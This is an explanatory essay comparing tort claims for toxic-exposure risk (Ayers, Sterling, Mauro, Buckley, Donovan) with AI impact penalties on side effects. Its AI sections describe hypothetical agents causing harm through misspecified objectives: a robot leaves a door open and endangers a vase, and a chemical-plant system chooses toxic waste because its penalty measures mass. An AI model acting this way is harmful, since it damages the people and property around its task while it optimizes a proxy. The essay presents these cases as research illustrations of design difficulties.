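# When a risk counts as harm: toxic exposure claims in tort law and AI penalties on probability and lost options

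## What a tort claim requires and what an AI impact penalty does

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets a person sue someone who has wronged them and recover money. In AI safety research, an impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from the reward of an AI agent (a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. Judges and designers both have to decide how to treat an act that has made harm more likely but has not yet led to any. Such an act is a risk imposition, whether or not harm follows.

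Suppose a woman drank for six years from a well that a landfill had contaminated with benzene and other carcinogens. She is healthy, but her chance of cancer is now higher than her background risk, the chance she would have had without the landfill, and it may stay higher for decades.

A household robot leaves the front door open on its way to the shops, so the wind can now knock over a vase inside. The vase is still standing when the robot reaches the shop. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss this example, which they take from earlier work.

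Should the landfill's operator already owe the woman something? And should the designers already take something off the robot's reward?

### The elements of negligence

Most personal-injury suits over toxic exposure allege negligence. Almost every American state requires the claimant to establish four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is an obligation to take reasonable care toward the claimant. Judges decide whether it exists as a question of law, and Smith (2023), writing on Iowa, notes that the details vary by state. Breach is a failure to take that care. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists the main considerations as how likely harm was, how severe it would be, and how burdensome the precautions were (quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*). The probability of harm therefore helps determine whether there was a breach.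 An operator who dumps solvents above an aquifer is careless on the day of the dumping, even if nobody ever falls ill, but carelessness alone does not entitle anyone to compensation.

Causation links the breach to the damage, and damage is the loss itself. On the traditional view, a threat of future harm is not damage, and courts that hold this view apply a present-injury rule, under which no claim exists until the claimant has suffered a physical injury. But the older *Restatement (Second)* defines "injury" as the invasion of a legally protected interest and adds that an injury can occur without any harm, which leaves room to argue that a raised risk is an injury. Courts have not settled the question. In August 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the Georgia Supreme Court held that people who want a defendant to pay for medical monitoring must first plead a "legally cognizable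 injury", and it declined to decide whether Georgia law offers that remedy.

The claimant must prove the facts by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that each must be more than 50% probable. Damages do not scale with that probability, so a claimant recovers for her whole illness if she shows a 51% probability that the defendant caused it, and nothing if she shows 49%. Many courts apply the same threshold to future illness and award damages for a disease that has not appeared only if it probably will.

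Suppose that 2% of people like the woman with the well would develop a certain cancer without the exposure, and that the exposure raises the figure to 3%. If she sues today, her chance of developing the disease is 3%, far below the threshold. If she waits and falls ill, the court will ask whether the landfill caused her cancer. The answer depends on the probability of causation, which is the excess risk divided by the total risk. Here that is 1% over 3%, or one third, so she fails again. Of 10,000 people with her exposure, 300 will develop the cancer, 100 of them because of the landfill, but on these figures alone none of the 300 can prove that the landfill caused her cancer. The probability of causation passes 50% only when an exposure more than doubles the background risk.

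Even then, a court may not be persuaded. Lawyers have long argued over a hypothetical case in which an unidentified bus injures someone and the only evidence is that most such buses are blue. *Lessons from Woburn* explains that this evidence describes a class of accidents and reveals little about the particular one, so a person can accept the odds and still hesitate to conclude that a blue bus did it. Much epidemiological evidence is of the same kind.

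### What latency does to a claim

In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson*, a 1987 decision on contaminated wells, the Supreme Court of New Jersey observed that a latent disease may appear ten or twenty years or more after the exposure that caused it. The court called proof of causation by far the hardest problem for claimants. It quoted from *Allen v. United States*, a 1984 case about fallout from nuclear tests, including a physician's evidence on what "cause" means for radiation. It means that a population with the dose shows more cancer than the same population would have shown without it, not that radiation produces every cancer or that everyone who receives a dose will get one. After twenty years, the defendant can also argue that something else in the claimant's life caused the disease.

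The delay between exposure and illness also creates a problem under statutes of limitations, which give a claimant a fixed period to sue, starting when the claim accrues. If the claim accrues at exposure, the period can run out long before the first symptom. Most states have therefore adopted a discovery rule, under which the period starts only when the claimant discovers the injury or should have discovered it. In 1986 Congress imposed such a rule on state-law suits over releases of hazardous substances.

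A statute of repose is harsher than a statute of limitations because it runs from the defendant's last wrongful act, regardless of what anyone could have known. The U.S. Supreme Court's *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014) concerned an electronics plant in Asheville, North Carolina, that had stored the solvent trichloroethylene. The company sold the site in 1987. Landowners learned in 2009 that their well water was contaminated and sued in 2011, 24 years after the sale, but North Carolina had a ten-year statute of repose. The Court held that the federal discovery rule displaces state limitation periods but not statutes of repose. North Carolina has since exempted groundwater contamination from its ten-year limit, as Barclay (2015) notes, and a federal appeals court later found the limit inapplicable to disease claims, according to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal analysis site. In other states,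 a statute of repose may still end a claim before the person becomes sick.

Another rule allows only one lawsuit for each wrong, to spare defendants and courts repeated suits over the same facts. New Jersey's version requires parties to bring all related claims against an opponent together. If courts applied the rule strictly to the woman with the well, suing now for the loss of her water supply would use up her claim for any later cancer, but if she waited for the cancer, she might lose the claim for the water. Federal judges once read Texas law this strictly in an asbestos case. They concluded that a worker with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, had to seek damages for any future cancer in the same suit, and so had to prove that the cancer was more likely than not to develop.

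Many courts have since relaxed the rule for latent disease. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the time limit for suing over a separate disease starts only when that disease becomes manifest. In *Ayers*, the New Jersey judges reasoned that nobody could have included a cancer claim in an earlier suit if that claim did not yet exist. In the Texas Supreme Court's *Pustejovsky v. Rapid-American Corp* (2000), a man who had settled an asbestosis suit in 1982 sued different defendants twelve years later over an asbestos-related cancer. The court let him proceed but limited its holding to asbestos diseases, as HarrisMartin's *Texas Supreme Court Says Plaintiffs Can Sue Twice* (2001) reported. These rulings also weaken a healthy claimant's argument for money now, because they make it more certain that she can sue later if she becomes ill.

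If a court tells someone to come back once she is sick, she bears the risk that the defendant will be unable to pay by then. Manville, for years the largest supplier of asbestos, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while its operations were still profitable. The Cato Institute put the pending claims at about 16,500, with 500 more arriving every month at a cost of over $40,000 each, and estimated the discounted cost of all present and future claims at more than $2 billion. Companies also dissolve, or sell the site and disappear.

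### How an impact penalty works

Designers often train an AI agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and learns from the results. At any moment the world is in some state, for example with the robot in the hall, the door shut and the vase whole. When the agent takes an action, such as opening the door, the world moves to a new state. Chance usually plays a part, so the designers use transition probabilities, which give the likelihood of each next state for every state and action. A program scores the states the agent reaches with a number called the reward, and training pushes the agent toward the behavior that earns the most reward on average. Impact penalties also require an action that does nothing, so that the other actions can be compared with it.

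The trouble with the shopping robot is that its reward mentions groceries and no vase. Lindner and colleagues give a general form that covers most proposals for a remedy:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward that the designers specified, mostly for the task. The baseline $b_t$ is the state, or distribution of states, with which they compare the actual one, such as what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The deviation measure $d$ is a formula for the distance between the two, and the weight $\lambda$, zero or larger, sets how much that distance reduces the reward. The result is the task reward minus a weight times the deviation from the baseline. There is much debate about which baseline and measure to use. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds that the method also requires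 a model of the world good enough to predict what an action will do.

In this example, again with invented numbers, the groceries are worth 10, and the wind has a 1% chance of breaking the vase in each minute that the door stands open. If the robot leaves the door open for a 20-minute trip, the vase breaks with a probability of about 18%. If it closes the door behind it, the effort reduces its reward by 0.2, but the vase is exposed for only one minute and the probability is 1%. The deviation is the probability of breakage that the robot adds compared with staying at home, and the penalty is subtracted once, as the robot walks away from the house.

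With $\lambda = 0$, the robot leaves the door open, because that scores 10 and closing it scores 9.8. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalty is 1.8 for leaving the door open and 0.1 for closing it. The scores become 8.2 and 9.7, so the robot closes the door. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, every trip scores below zero, so the robot stays at home.

The useful weights span a wide range in this toy case, but Lindner and colleagues, citing earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein, warn that the range can be very small and hard to find safely. A designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps can go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

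Designers use this indirect method instead of adding the vase to the reward because the vase is only one of the things the agent could disturb. The task itself is fairly easy to specify, but nobody can list in advance everything else the reward would have to cover. People have mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to be bad, and penalizing change is a crude stand-in for the missing list. Naiff and Goel describe the hope that low impact might be an easier objective to give an AI than the full range of human values. They connect it to a problem posed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is to have an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate "and do nothing else".

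Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The system would choose a reaction that yields a little toxic waste over one that yields a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty's weight does not help, because the penalty measures mass rather than harm. To fix it, the designers must say which changes are bad, which means writing part of the list they had hoped to avoid.

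### Three moments at which to charge for a risk

In *Ayers*, the New Jersey judges asked at what stage of a toxic injury tort law should make the responsible party pay. The same question applies to the robot, but this is an inference from the rules of the court and of Lindner and colleagues, who do not draw the comparison themselves. The possible answers are when someone creates the risk, when the risk materializes, or never.

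A court that allows an increased-risk claim, which seeks money now for a disease that may come later, holds the defendant liable once the risk is created. An award for medical monitoring also comes at this point, but it covers only the cost of tests. The penalty in the vase example works the same way, since the robot loses reward as it walks off, whether or not the wind later breaks the vase. Under the present-injury rule, the defendant is not liable until the plaintiff becomes ill. A designer can delay the penalty in the same way by setting the deviation to zero while the vase stands and to one if it breaks.

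This change of timing need not affect an agent that maximizes average reward. An 18% chance of losing 10 later is worth the same as a certain loss of 1.8 now, so the robot closes the door in either case. A polluter who expected to pay in full for every cancer it caused would have a similar reason to line its landfill. The timing matters when the later charge might never be imposed. A robot's training run may end before the wind picks up, and Naiff and Goel list as an open difficulty how far ahead an agent must look to catch delayed effects. Because cancers take years to appear, a statute of repose may bar the claim against the polluter, the polluter may be bankrupt, or the probability of causation may be only one third. A rule that charges only when harm occurs can then amount to never charging, and the New Jersey judges conceded that a healthy claimant refused now might never recover. An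 impact penalty will also never charge for a broken vase if its deviation measure leaves the vase out.

In tort, the timing of the charge also affects who receives the money, because damages go to a person. Nobody receives the reward that the robot loses in training. In the earlier example, charging when the risk is created would spread the money over 10,000 people, most of whom will stay well, while charging when the risk materializes would reserve it for those who fall ill.

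Medical cases about loss of chance resemble exposure claims but need separate treatment. In a loss-of-chance case, a doctor's negligence has reduced a patient's probability of a better outcome, and the patient or the family sues for that reduction. By then the bad outcome has usually happened. The court knows that the patient died or that the cancer came back, but it cannot know whether careful treatment would have prevented it. When a healthy person sues after a toxic exposure, the uncertainty is about whether they will become ill at all.

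*Evers v. Dollinger*, a 1984 New Jersey case discussed in *Ayers*, shows the difference. A doctor had failed to diagnose a woman's breast cancer, and the disease had recurred by the time the state's highest court ruled. The court allowed her to try to prove that the negligence had increased the risk of spread and that the increase was a substantial factor in the recurrence. It left open whether increased risk alone would be enough. The woman with the contaminated well cannot rely on that ruling while she remains healthy, because she has no illness to connect to the risk.

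## Increased cancer risk from contaminated wells: Ayers v. Jackson Township

Residents of the Legler section of Jackson Township, New Jersey, drank contaminated well water for up to six years. None of them sued over an illness, but they asked the township to pay for their emotional distress, their reduced quality of life, regular medical examinations, and their increased risk of disease.

### The landfill and the verdict

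The township opened the Legler landfill in 1972, when an older one was full. It lay above the Cohansey aquifer, the main source for the shallow wells nearby, as Margaret Conomos noted in a health census of the area for the state. The state's permit excluded liquid industrial waste and limited how close to the groundwater the township could bury anything. The township ignored the depth limit and did not monitor the liquids that went into the trenches. In November 1978, after tests had found toxic chemicals in a number of wells, the Board of Health told residents to stop drinking the water and to limit washing in it. The township then delivered water by truck. Households that needed some tied a white cloth to the mailbox and received a 40-gallon barrel weighing over 100 pounds, which they had to drag indoors.

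The residents' experts identified twelve chemicals in the wells, four of them known carcinogens. The 339 residents sought damages under New Jersey's Tort Claims Act, which limits claims against public bodies. The jury found the township's conduct "palpably unreasonable", the Act's standard for liability, and awarded $15,854,392.78. Individual awards varied with the claimant's age, distance from the landfill and exposure.

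| Claim | Jury's award | Appellate Division | State supreme court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty months without running water ("quality of life") | $5,396,940 | Upheld | Upheld |
| Emotional distress | $2,056,480 | Struck out | Struck out |
| Annual medical surveillance | $8,204,500 | Struck out | Restored |
| Miscellaneous expenses | About $196,500 | Not at issue | Not at issue |
| Increased risk of disease | None: the trial judge had dismissed the claim | Refused | Refused |

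The Supreme Court of New Jersey rejected the distress award because the defendant was a town, and the Act bars damages from public bodies for pain and suffering. The court held that this bar covers fear and anxiety, though it did not doubt that the residents had felt them. It upheld the award for the lost water, which it treated as compensation for interference with property. That left about $13.8 million, less $850,000 that the township's engineer had already paid to settle.

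### Why the court paid for tests but not for risk

Joseph Highland, the residents' toxicologist, testified that the water had raised their risk of cancer. He could not quantify the increase because too little was known about how the chemicals interact, and for at least six of them there were no data on whether they cause cancer. The court accepted that a jury could still have found the risk medically significant. It also held that an increased risk of disease from a significant exposure is an "injury" under the Act.

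Yet the court refused to award damages for that injury. A jury would have had to put a dollar value on diseases that might never develop, with no evidence of how likely they were. The judges also expected many similar claims and higher insurance rates, and the official commentary on the Act advised courts to be cautious about new kinds of claim against public bodies. A dissenting justice objected that courts compensate people for assault, trespass and damage to reputation, which are also hard to measure. The majority answered that those wrongs have already happened by the time of trial, whereas the disease may never occur.

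That answer is weaker than it looks, because the court had just held that an increase in risk is itself an injury, and that injury had already happened too. The lack of a figure for the increased risk is the better ground, and the court limited its ruling to cases without one. It left open whether someone could recover under the Act with evidence that the disease was reasonably probable.

The same unmeasured risk still justified $8.2 million for medical surveillance, the court's term for medical monitoring. The judges reasoned that the two claims protect different interests. An increased-risk claim is for damage to the plaintiff's health and life expectancy, while a surveillance claim is for the cost of examinations that doctors advise and that she would not need if the landfill had not leaked. Susan Daum, a physician specializing in diseases caused by toxic substances, had listed the tests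 and estimated the yearly cost of each, which gave the jury a basis for the amount.

The court borrowed an example from a federal case about orphans who had survived a plane crash. A motorcyclist runs a red light and knocks down a man, who lands on his head. Doctors order tests that find nothing, but the motorcyclist should still pay the large bill. By the same reasoning, yearly examinations could be sensible for a child from Legler even if her chance of cancer was only slightly above the national average, since the decision to test also depends on how serious the disease is and how much early diagnosis helps. The court added that an award for medical surveillance makes a polluter pay when the link between its conduct and the exposure is easiest to prove.

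In practice the two kinds of payment were more alike than this reasoning suggests. Residents received the surveillance money, about $24,000 each on average, as a lump sum they could spend on anything. The court recommended that later cases against public bodies use a supervised fund that would pay only for examinations people actually had, but it thought imposing one would be unfair to claimants whose trial was already over.

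### Cases in which the risk had a number

The chemical company Velsicol buried 300,000 drums of waste from pesticide production in Hardeman County, Tennessee, between 1964 and 1973. Carbon tetrachloride and chloroform reached the neighbors' wells. A federal trial judge awarded five representative claimants about $5.3 million in compensation and the whole class $7.5 million in punitive damages. *Sterling v. Velsicol* (Siegel and Salvesen, 1987) uses the decision to argue for a new rule on increased risk.

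The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result. Judge Guy (1988), in *Woodrow Sterling, et al. v. Velsicol Chemical Corporation*, noted that the trial judge had found a 25 to 30% increased risk of cancer and other diseases. He called this a "mere possibility", because no expert had put the chance above 50%, and ordered the trial judge to remove whatever part of the awards compensated for that risk. The claimants lost this part of the case even though the court accepted that the water had already damaged their kidneys and livers.

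The 25 to 30% figure is ambiguous. It could describe a relative increase, in which case a 25% rise would take a background risk of 2% to only 2.5%, or it could describe the chance of serious disease itself, which would be far more alarming. Since the judges compared the figure with a 50% chance, they seem to have read it as the chance of disease, and so to have dismissed a one-in-four chance as speculation.

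The judges did allow damages for the fear of cancer. Judge Guy held that these damages do not depend on the probability of getting the disease. But the judges cut the awards from a range of $50,000 to $250,000 down to a range of $18,000 to $72,000, guided by a Tennessee case in which people who had used contaminated water for eight months received $6,000 each. The reduced awards come to $9,000 for each year of exposure. Longer exposure usually means a larger dose, so the awards for fear may have tracked the added cancer risk more closely than the court intended.

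Roger Mauro, the plaintiff in *Mauro v. Raymark* (1989), worked with asbestos insulation as a repairman and steamfitter at a New Jersey state hospital from 1964 until the 1970s. His doctor found scarring of the lining of his lungs and testified to a "high probability" that he was at increased risk of cancer, which is a much weaker claim than a high probability of cancer. Mauro's lawyer wanted to introduce studies in which between 20 and 43% of people with asbestos-related disease eventually died of cancer. The trial judge excluded the studies because the doctor's report had not mentioned them, and did not let the jury consider Mauro's increased risk of cancer. The jury awarded him $7,500 after hearing evidence on his present condition, his fear of cancer and the cost of checkups.

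Justice Stein, who had also written the majority opinion in *Ayers*, upheld this result. The defendants were private companies, so the caution due to public bodies no longer applied, and he relied on the general rule that claimants recover for future harm only if it will probably occur. Under this rule, a person with an injured knee cannot claim for future arthritis unless it is probable. The excluded studies would not have helped Mauro, since even their highest figure was below 50%.

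Under the rule, recovery drops sharply at the threshold. In 1986 another federal appeals court had let an asbestos worker with a better than even chance of cancer recover for cancer he did not yet have. If the disease would cost a worker $500,000, he can recover the whole sum with a 51% chance of cancer, although he has a 49% chance of never needing the money. With a 43% chance, he recovers nothing for the cancer. A federal trial judge in New Jersey, faced with evidence of a 40 to 45% risk, doubted that anyone could clearly distinguish "reasonable probability" from "greatly increased probability" and left the question to the jury. Stein admitted that his own solution was "imperfect".

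Connecticut avoided the drop in *Petriello v. Kalman* (1990), a malpractice case. A doctor perforated a woman's uterus during an operation after her fetus had died, and surgeons had to remove part of her bowel. According to PastPaperHero's *Petriello v. Kalman*, a summary for law students, this left adhesions, bands of scar tissue that raise the risk of later problems. Her expert put the chance of a future bowel obstruction at between 8 and 16%, far below the figures in *Sterling* and *Mauro*. The court held that she could still recover for that risk, in proportion to its likelihood. If an obstruction would cost her $100,000 and the chance were 12%, she would receive $12,000.

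The Connecticut judges reasoned that a court cannot reopen an award once it learns what happened, so an all-or-nothing threshold pays some people in full for harm that never occurs and gives others nothing for harm that does. Their alternative was proportional liability, which other courts have used for patients who lost a chance of recovery. But LexPlug's *Petriello v. Kalman* summarizes the rule as covering a claimant whose *present* injury increases the risk of future harm. Petriello had a perforated uterus and a shortened bowel, while the residents of Legler had no diagnosed illness. Highland testified that the chemicals had already damaged the residents' genetic material, but whether such damage counts as an injury is a separate dispute.

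### Probability of causation and the doubling of risk

A claimant who is already ill must show that the exposure probably caused the disease, but no longer has to show that the disease is probable. If the only evidence is statistical, the probability of causation is calculated from the relative risk.

Let $b$ be the background risk and let $r$ be the relative risk, which is the risk of exposed people divided by the background risk. The total risk after exposure is then $rb$, and the excess due to the exposure is $rb - b$. Dividing the excess by the total gives

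$$PC = \frac{rb - b}{rb} = \frac{r-1}{r} = 1 - \frac{1}{r}$$

The landfill raised the risk from 2% to 3%, a relative risk of 1.5, so the formula gives the same one-third probability of causation found earlier. At a relative risk of 2, half of the cases among exposed people are due to the exposure. A claimant who must show a probability above 50% therefore needs a relative risk above 2, known as the "doubling-of-risk threshold". The probability of causation is 67% at a relative risk of 3 and 80% at 5.

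The background risk $b$ cancels out of the formula, which produces odd results. A chemical that raises the risk of a rare cancer from one in a million to three in a million passes the threshold, while one that raises the risk of a common cancer from 20% to 39% fails, although it adds 19 cases for every hundred people exposed.

A claimant can also fail one test and pass the other. If the people in *Sterling* had a background risk of 5% (an invented figure) and the water raised it to 30%, their chance of disease was too small for a court to compensate them while they were well. But their relative risk would be 6, so anyone among them who later became ill would have an 83% probability of causation. Waiting can therefore help some claimants, but not the woman with the well, whose total risk of 3% and relative risk of 1.5 are both too low.

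Many people have objected to treating the doubling of risk as a strict requirement. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued that the formula counts only extra cases, and that an exposure can also contribute to a case that would have occurred anyway. For example, a chemical might cause no additional cancers but bring on every cancer ten years earlier. The number of cases over a lifetime would not change, so the relative risk would be 1 and the formula would return zero, even though each patient loses ten years of health. The formula can therefore understate the probability of causation when an exposure speeds up disease.

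A claimant may also differ from the average member of the group studied. She may have had a higher dose, and she may not smoke or have a family history of the disease. In *Landrigan v. Celotex Corp.* (1992), a man who had worked with asbestos died of colon cancer, and one of the experts relied on his exposure and lack of other risk factors as well as on epidemiology. New Jersey's highest court refused to require a doubled risk and treated it as one piece of evidence among others. This approach can also hurt a claimant. A study that shows a relative risk of 2.5 may be small or biased, and a strong family history may explain her illness better.

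The threshold also distorts what polluters pay. In the earlier example, the landfill caused 100 cancers among 10,000 people, and its operator would pay for none of them. If the landfill had raised the risk from 2% to 6%, the relative risk would be 3, and all 600 people who became ill could show a 67% probability of causation. The operator would then pay for 600 cancers after causing 400. Better epidemiology would not correct this, because the error comes from combining a threshold with full damages.

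### A second suit if cancer comes

Under the two-disease rule, a person can sue again when a separate disease appears. Much of the argument for early payment had rested on the absence of such a rule. As Stein pointed out in *Mauro*, commentators wanted courts to recognize increased-risk claims mainly to get around time limits and the ban on second suits, and to let exposed people recover monitoring costs and damages for distress. New Jersey had by then addressed most of these concerns separately. Nobody would pay for a cancer Mauro never developed, and if he did develop one, a jury could value an actual illness instead of guessing at a future one.

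Pennsylvania courts at that time started the limitations period for every asbestos disease when a worker learned of the first one, so he could not wait for cancer before suing over it. They therefore let him present evidence of *possible* future disease. The Connecticut court in *Petriello* also assumed that the plaintiff had only one chance to recover. Courts have a strong reason to award damages for risk when a plaintiff gets only one trial, but that reason largely disappears when a second trial is available.

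A second trial does not make causation any easier to prove. In *Ayers*, the jury's finding that the township had contaminated the wells would still bind the township in a later suit, so a resident with cancer would have to show only that the water caused the cancer. The court acknowledged that this is the hard part. The two-disease rule gives real protection to people whose risk more than doubled, or who have good individual evidence, provided the defendant can still pay.

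### Paying at the time of exposure

David Rosenberg, a law professor, made the best-known case for a different system in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984). He proposed that a polluter pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the disease, whether that is above or below 50%, and that courts decide the claims of an exposed population together. Glen Robinson, in *Probabilistic Causation and Compensation for Tortious Risk* (1985), proposed basing liability on the risk itself, so that a defendant could owe money before anyone falls ill.

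Suppose each cancer near the landfill causes a loss of $1 million, so the 100 cancers the operator caused amount to a loss of $100 million. If it pays at exposure, each of the 10,000 people receives 1% of $1 million, or $10,000. If it pays in proportion when people fall ill, each of the 300 patients receives one third of $1 million. Either way the operator pays $100 million in total, which gives it the right incentive to prevent the leak. Under the ordinary rules it pays nothing for the cancers. Payment at exposure also avoids the long wait in which witnesses die and companies dissolve.

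Courts objected that such payments would undercompensate people who develop cancer and be a windfall to those who do not. The judge in *Anderson v. W.R. Grace & Co.* (1986), the federal case about contaminated wells in Woburn, Massachusetts, gave this as one reason for refusing a claim for unquantified risk. In the example, a patient with a million-dollar loss would have received $10,000 some years earlier, and 9,700 people without cancer would each have received the same amount.

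Insurance is the usual answer to this objection, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey cited Rosenberg among those who recommended it for future medical costs. Each exposed person could spend her $10,000 on a policy that pays if she develops this cancer. Insurers can't tell which cancers the landfill caused, so the policy would have to cover all 300 expected cases. Leaving aside interest and the insurer's costs, $100 million divided among 300 patients is about $333,000 each. Insurance therefore turns payment at exposure into Rosenberg's proportional payment at illness, if people buy the policy or a court runs a fund for them.

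Each patient still recovers only a third of their losses. That is the landfill's share for the group as a whole, but 100 of the patients would have stayed well without the landfill, and they receive no more than the 200 who would have fallen ill anyway. Supporters of the scheme can fairly answer that the ordinary rules would give those 100 people nothing.

Stein objected in *Mauro* that society would pay, through higher insurance premiums and product prices, for diseases that never occur. This objection is not strong if the risk estimates are right, because total damages then equal the loss from the diseases that do occur. It is stronger if juries guess, as they would have had to in *Ayers*. Reliable estimates often come from counting deaths among earlier victims, as in the asbestos studies, but a new mixture of chemicals in an aquifer may have no earlier victims.

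When the court decided *Ayers* in 1987, most academic writers favored compensation for significant increases in risk, though many wanted it to come from a statutory fund rather than juries. An advisory group set up under the federal Superfund law of 1980 had recommended a no-fault fund for victims of hazardous waste, but no legislature had adopted that plan. The court asked the New Jersey legislature to consider the problem. Compensating people when they are exposed would be most useful where scientists have measured a substance's effect well and found that it less than doubles the risk, since people who fall ill after such an exposure have little to gain from a later suit.

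## Paying for medical tests before illness: Metro-North v. Buckley and Donovan v. Philip Morris

The residents of Legler received money for yearly medical examinations but not for the risk that made them advisable. By 1997, courts in Utah, California and Pennsylvania had also let healthy people claim the cost of tests. That June, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the same kind of claim, this time in a case where experts had quantified the risk.

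### The pipefitter's claim

Michael Buckley repaired steam pipes in the tunnels beneath New York's Grand Central Terminal. To reach the pipes, he and his colleagues had to hammer and slice off asbestos insulation. They had no protective gear, and the fans that cooled the tunnels blew the dust about. The men came out white from head to foot and became known as "the snowmen of Grand Central". According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), Buckley's job exposed him to asbestos for about an hour each working day from 1985 to 1988. His employer, Metro-North, did not tell the workers what the dust was until August 1987. It then gave them respirators and plastic bags to contain the asbestos, but the respirators slid down their sweating faces and the bags melted on the hot pipes.

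Buckley had smoked up to a pack a day for 15 years. Even allowing for that, his two experts concluded that the asbestos had raised his chance of dying from cancer or another asbestos disease, by 1 to 5 percentage points in one estimate and 1 to 3 in the other. His regular checkups, which began in 1989, had found nothing. He sued as the test plaintiff for as many as 140 workers, seeking damages for his fear of cancer and $34,200 for extra checkups, at $950 a year for 36 years.

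Metro-North admitted negligence. But Buckley had sued under the Federal Employers' Liability Act, which lets a railroad worker recover for an "injury" that results from the employer's negligence. The railroad denied that Buckley, who was healthy, had been injured.

All nine justices rejected the claim for fear. Justice Breyer, writing for seven of them, held that contact with a substance that may cause disease many years later is not the kind of "physical impact" that entitles a worker to damages for fright. He doubted that a jury could tell whether someone's alarm at a rise in mortality risk from, say, 23% to 28% was reasonable and genuine. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stevens, thought Buckley's contact with the dust clearly was a physical impact, but she rejected the claim because he had never sought professional help for his distress and offered no medical evidence of it.

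### The objections to a lump sum, and Ginsburg's answer

The justices divided over paying for the checkups. Both sides accepted that a worker who develops symptoms can recover the cost of monitoring. The appeals court had gone further. As Breyer read its opinion, it let workers without symptoms bring an ordinary tort claim for a lump sum, even if insurance already covered the tests. Breyer reviewed the state cases that allowed monitoring claims, including *Ayers*, and found that the judges had been uneasy about lump sums, for what he considered good reasons. Some had recommended a supervised fund, and an Arizona court had ruled out a lump sum.

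Buckley could claim only for tests beyond those that doctors would recommend to him anyway, and these extra tests were hard to identify. His own expert conceded that the American Cancer Society already recommended regular colon screening. The expert also would not rule out that a smoker like Buckley would benefit from chest X-rays even without the asbestos exposure. Scientists may never have studied whether a particular exposure calls for extra tests, because the question arises in lawsuits and they see no medical need to answer it.

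Breyer also worried about how many people could sue. He cited estimates that 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work and 3 million workers to benzene. If healthy people sued in such numbers, less money might remain for people who were already sick. He compared Buckley's claim with the settlements that a group of asbestos manufacturers had paid between 1988 and 1993, which averaged about $12,500 for injured claimants and $8,810 for those without cancer. Buckley, who was healthy, was asking for nearly three times the average paid to injured claimants.

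That comparison overstates the gap. Buckley's $34,200 would be paid over 36 years, which at 3% interest is equivalent to a lump sum of about $20,700. The settlements were compromises with one group of companies, and a sick worker could often collect from others as well. But the worry behind the comparison was fair, since claims had already bankrupted asbestos companies.

The other difficulty was that a lump sum could go to people who would have had the tests free, because a tort defendant ordinarily has to pay a claimant's medical costs even if the claimant's insurer would have paid them. Federal regulations also already required many employers to provide checkups for workers exposed to asbestos.

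Ginsburg answered most of these points by defining the injury narrowly, as the extra expense of the tests a reasonable doctor would order for Buckley beyond those the doctor would order for an unexposed person. If a railroad supplied those tests itself, its workers would have no expense and so no claim. Breyer replied that under the ordinary rule they could collect anyway. His reply works for tests that a health insurer provides but is doubtful for tests that the employer provides, because courts normally credit a defendant with what it has already paid.

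Ginsburg did not expect a flood of claims either, because few people could prove that an employer had negligently exposed them to a known hazard and substantially raised their risk. Juries in tort trials routinely settle disagreements like the one among doctors over which tests are best. She also took the workplace regulations as evidence that monitoring was worthwhile. Buckley's lawyer told the Court that Metro-North had escaped the duty to provide checkups only because it had failed to measure the dust.

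Ginsburg's best objection was that a court that dislikes lump sums should change the form of payment instead of rejecting the claim. Federal procedure allows a court to grant relief that a party did not ask for. The majority said it took no view on narrower rules, and Ginsburg complained that she could not tell whether Buckley had lost or could go back and ask for a fund to pay for the tests. The Court was interpreting a federal statute on railroad workers, so state courts remained free to decide the question for themselves.

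### Smokers who asked for scans

Kathleen Donovan and Patricia Cawley smoked Marlboros and had no sign of lung cancer. In 2006 they sued Philip Morris on behalf of a proposed class of Massachusetts residents aged 50 or over who had smoked at least 20 pack-years of Marlboros (a pack-year is a pack a day for one year) and who still smoked or had quit within a year of the suit. They argued that Philip Morris could have made a safer cigarette but sold one with more carcinogens than necessary.

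The plaintiffs in *Donovan* asked not for money but for a court-supervised program of low-dose computed tomography, a chest scan that can find small tumors, at Philip Morris's expense. This weakened the objections raised in *Buckley*, because the plaintiffs would receive no cash to spend on other things and the dispute concerned one test for one disease.

Philip Morris replied that Massachusetts law required a physical injury with objective symptoms. The smokers' experts described subclinical changes in the lungs, meaning changes that cause no symptoms. Smoke inflames the airways, makes it harder for the lungs to clear themselves, destroys some of the air spaces, and damages genes in the airway cells and the mechanisms that repair those genes. The federal judge asked the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts whether these changes were enough to support a claim.

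Spina (2009), in *Donovan v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, wrote for a unanimous court that smokers without symptoms could recover the cost of medical tests. Courts required symptoms in claims for emotional distress to guard against false claims, he reasoned, but these smokers wanted only medical expenses. He compared them with a baby whom someone has violently shaken, whose family can recover the cost of a brain examination even if it finds nothing wrong. In his view, tort law had developed around blunt impacts and had to adapt to substances whose effects take years to appear. *Tort Law — Proof of Harm in Tobacco Cases* (2010), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, similarly observes that advances in medicine have blurred the line between present illness and the risk of future illness.

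The ruling was narrower than this language suggests. Spina noted that the smokers had not asked the court to treat an increased risk of cancer as grounds for full damages, and he required them to show at least a change in their cells. He did not decide whether someone who needs tests after a dangerous exposure but shows no such change could also bring a claim.

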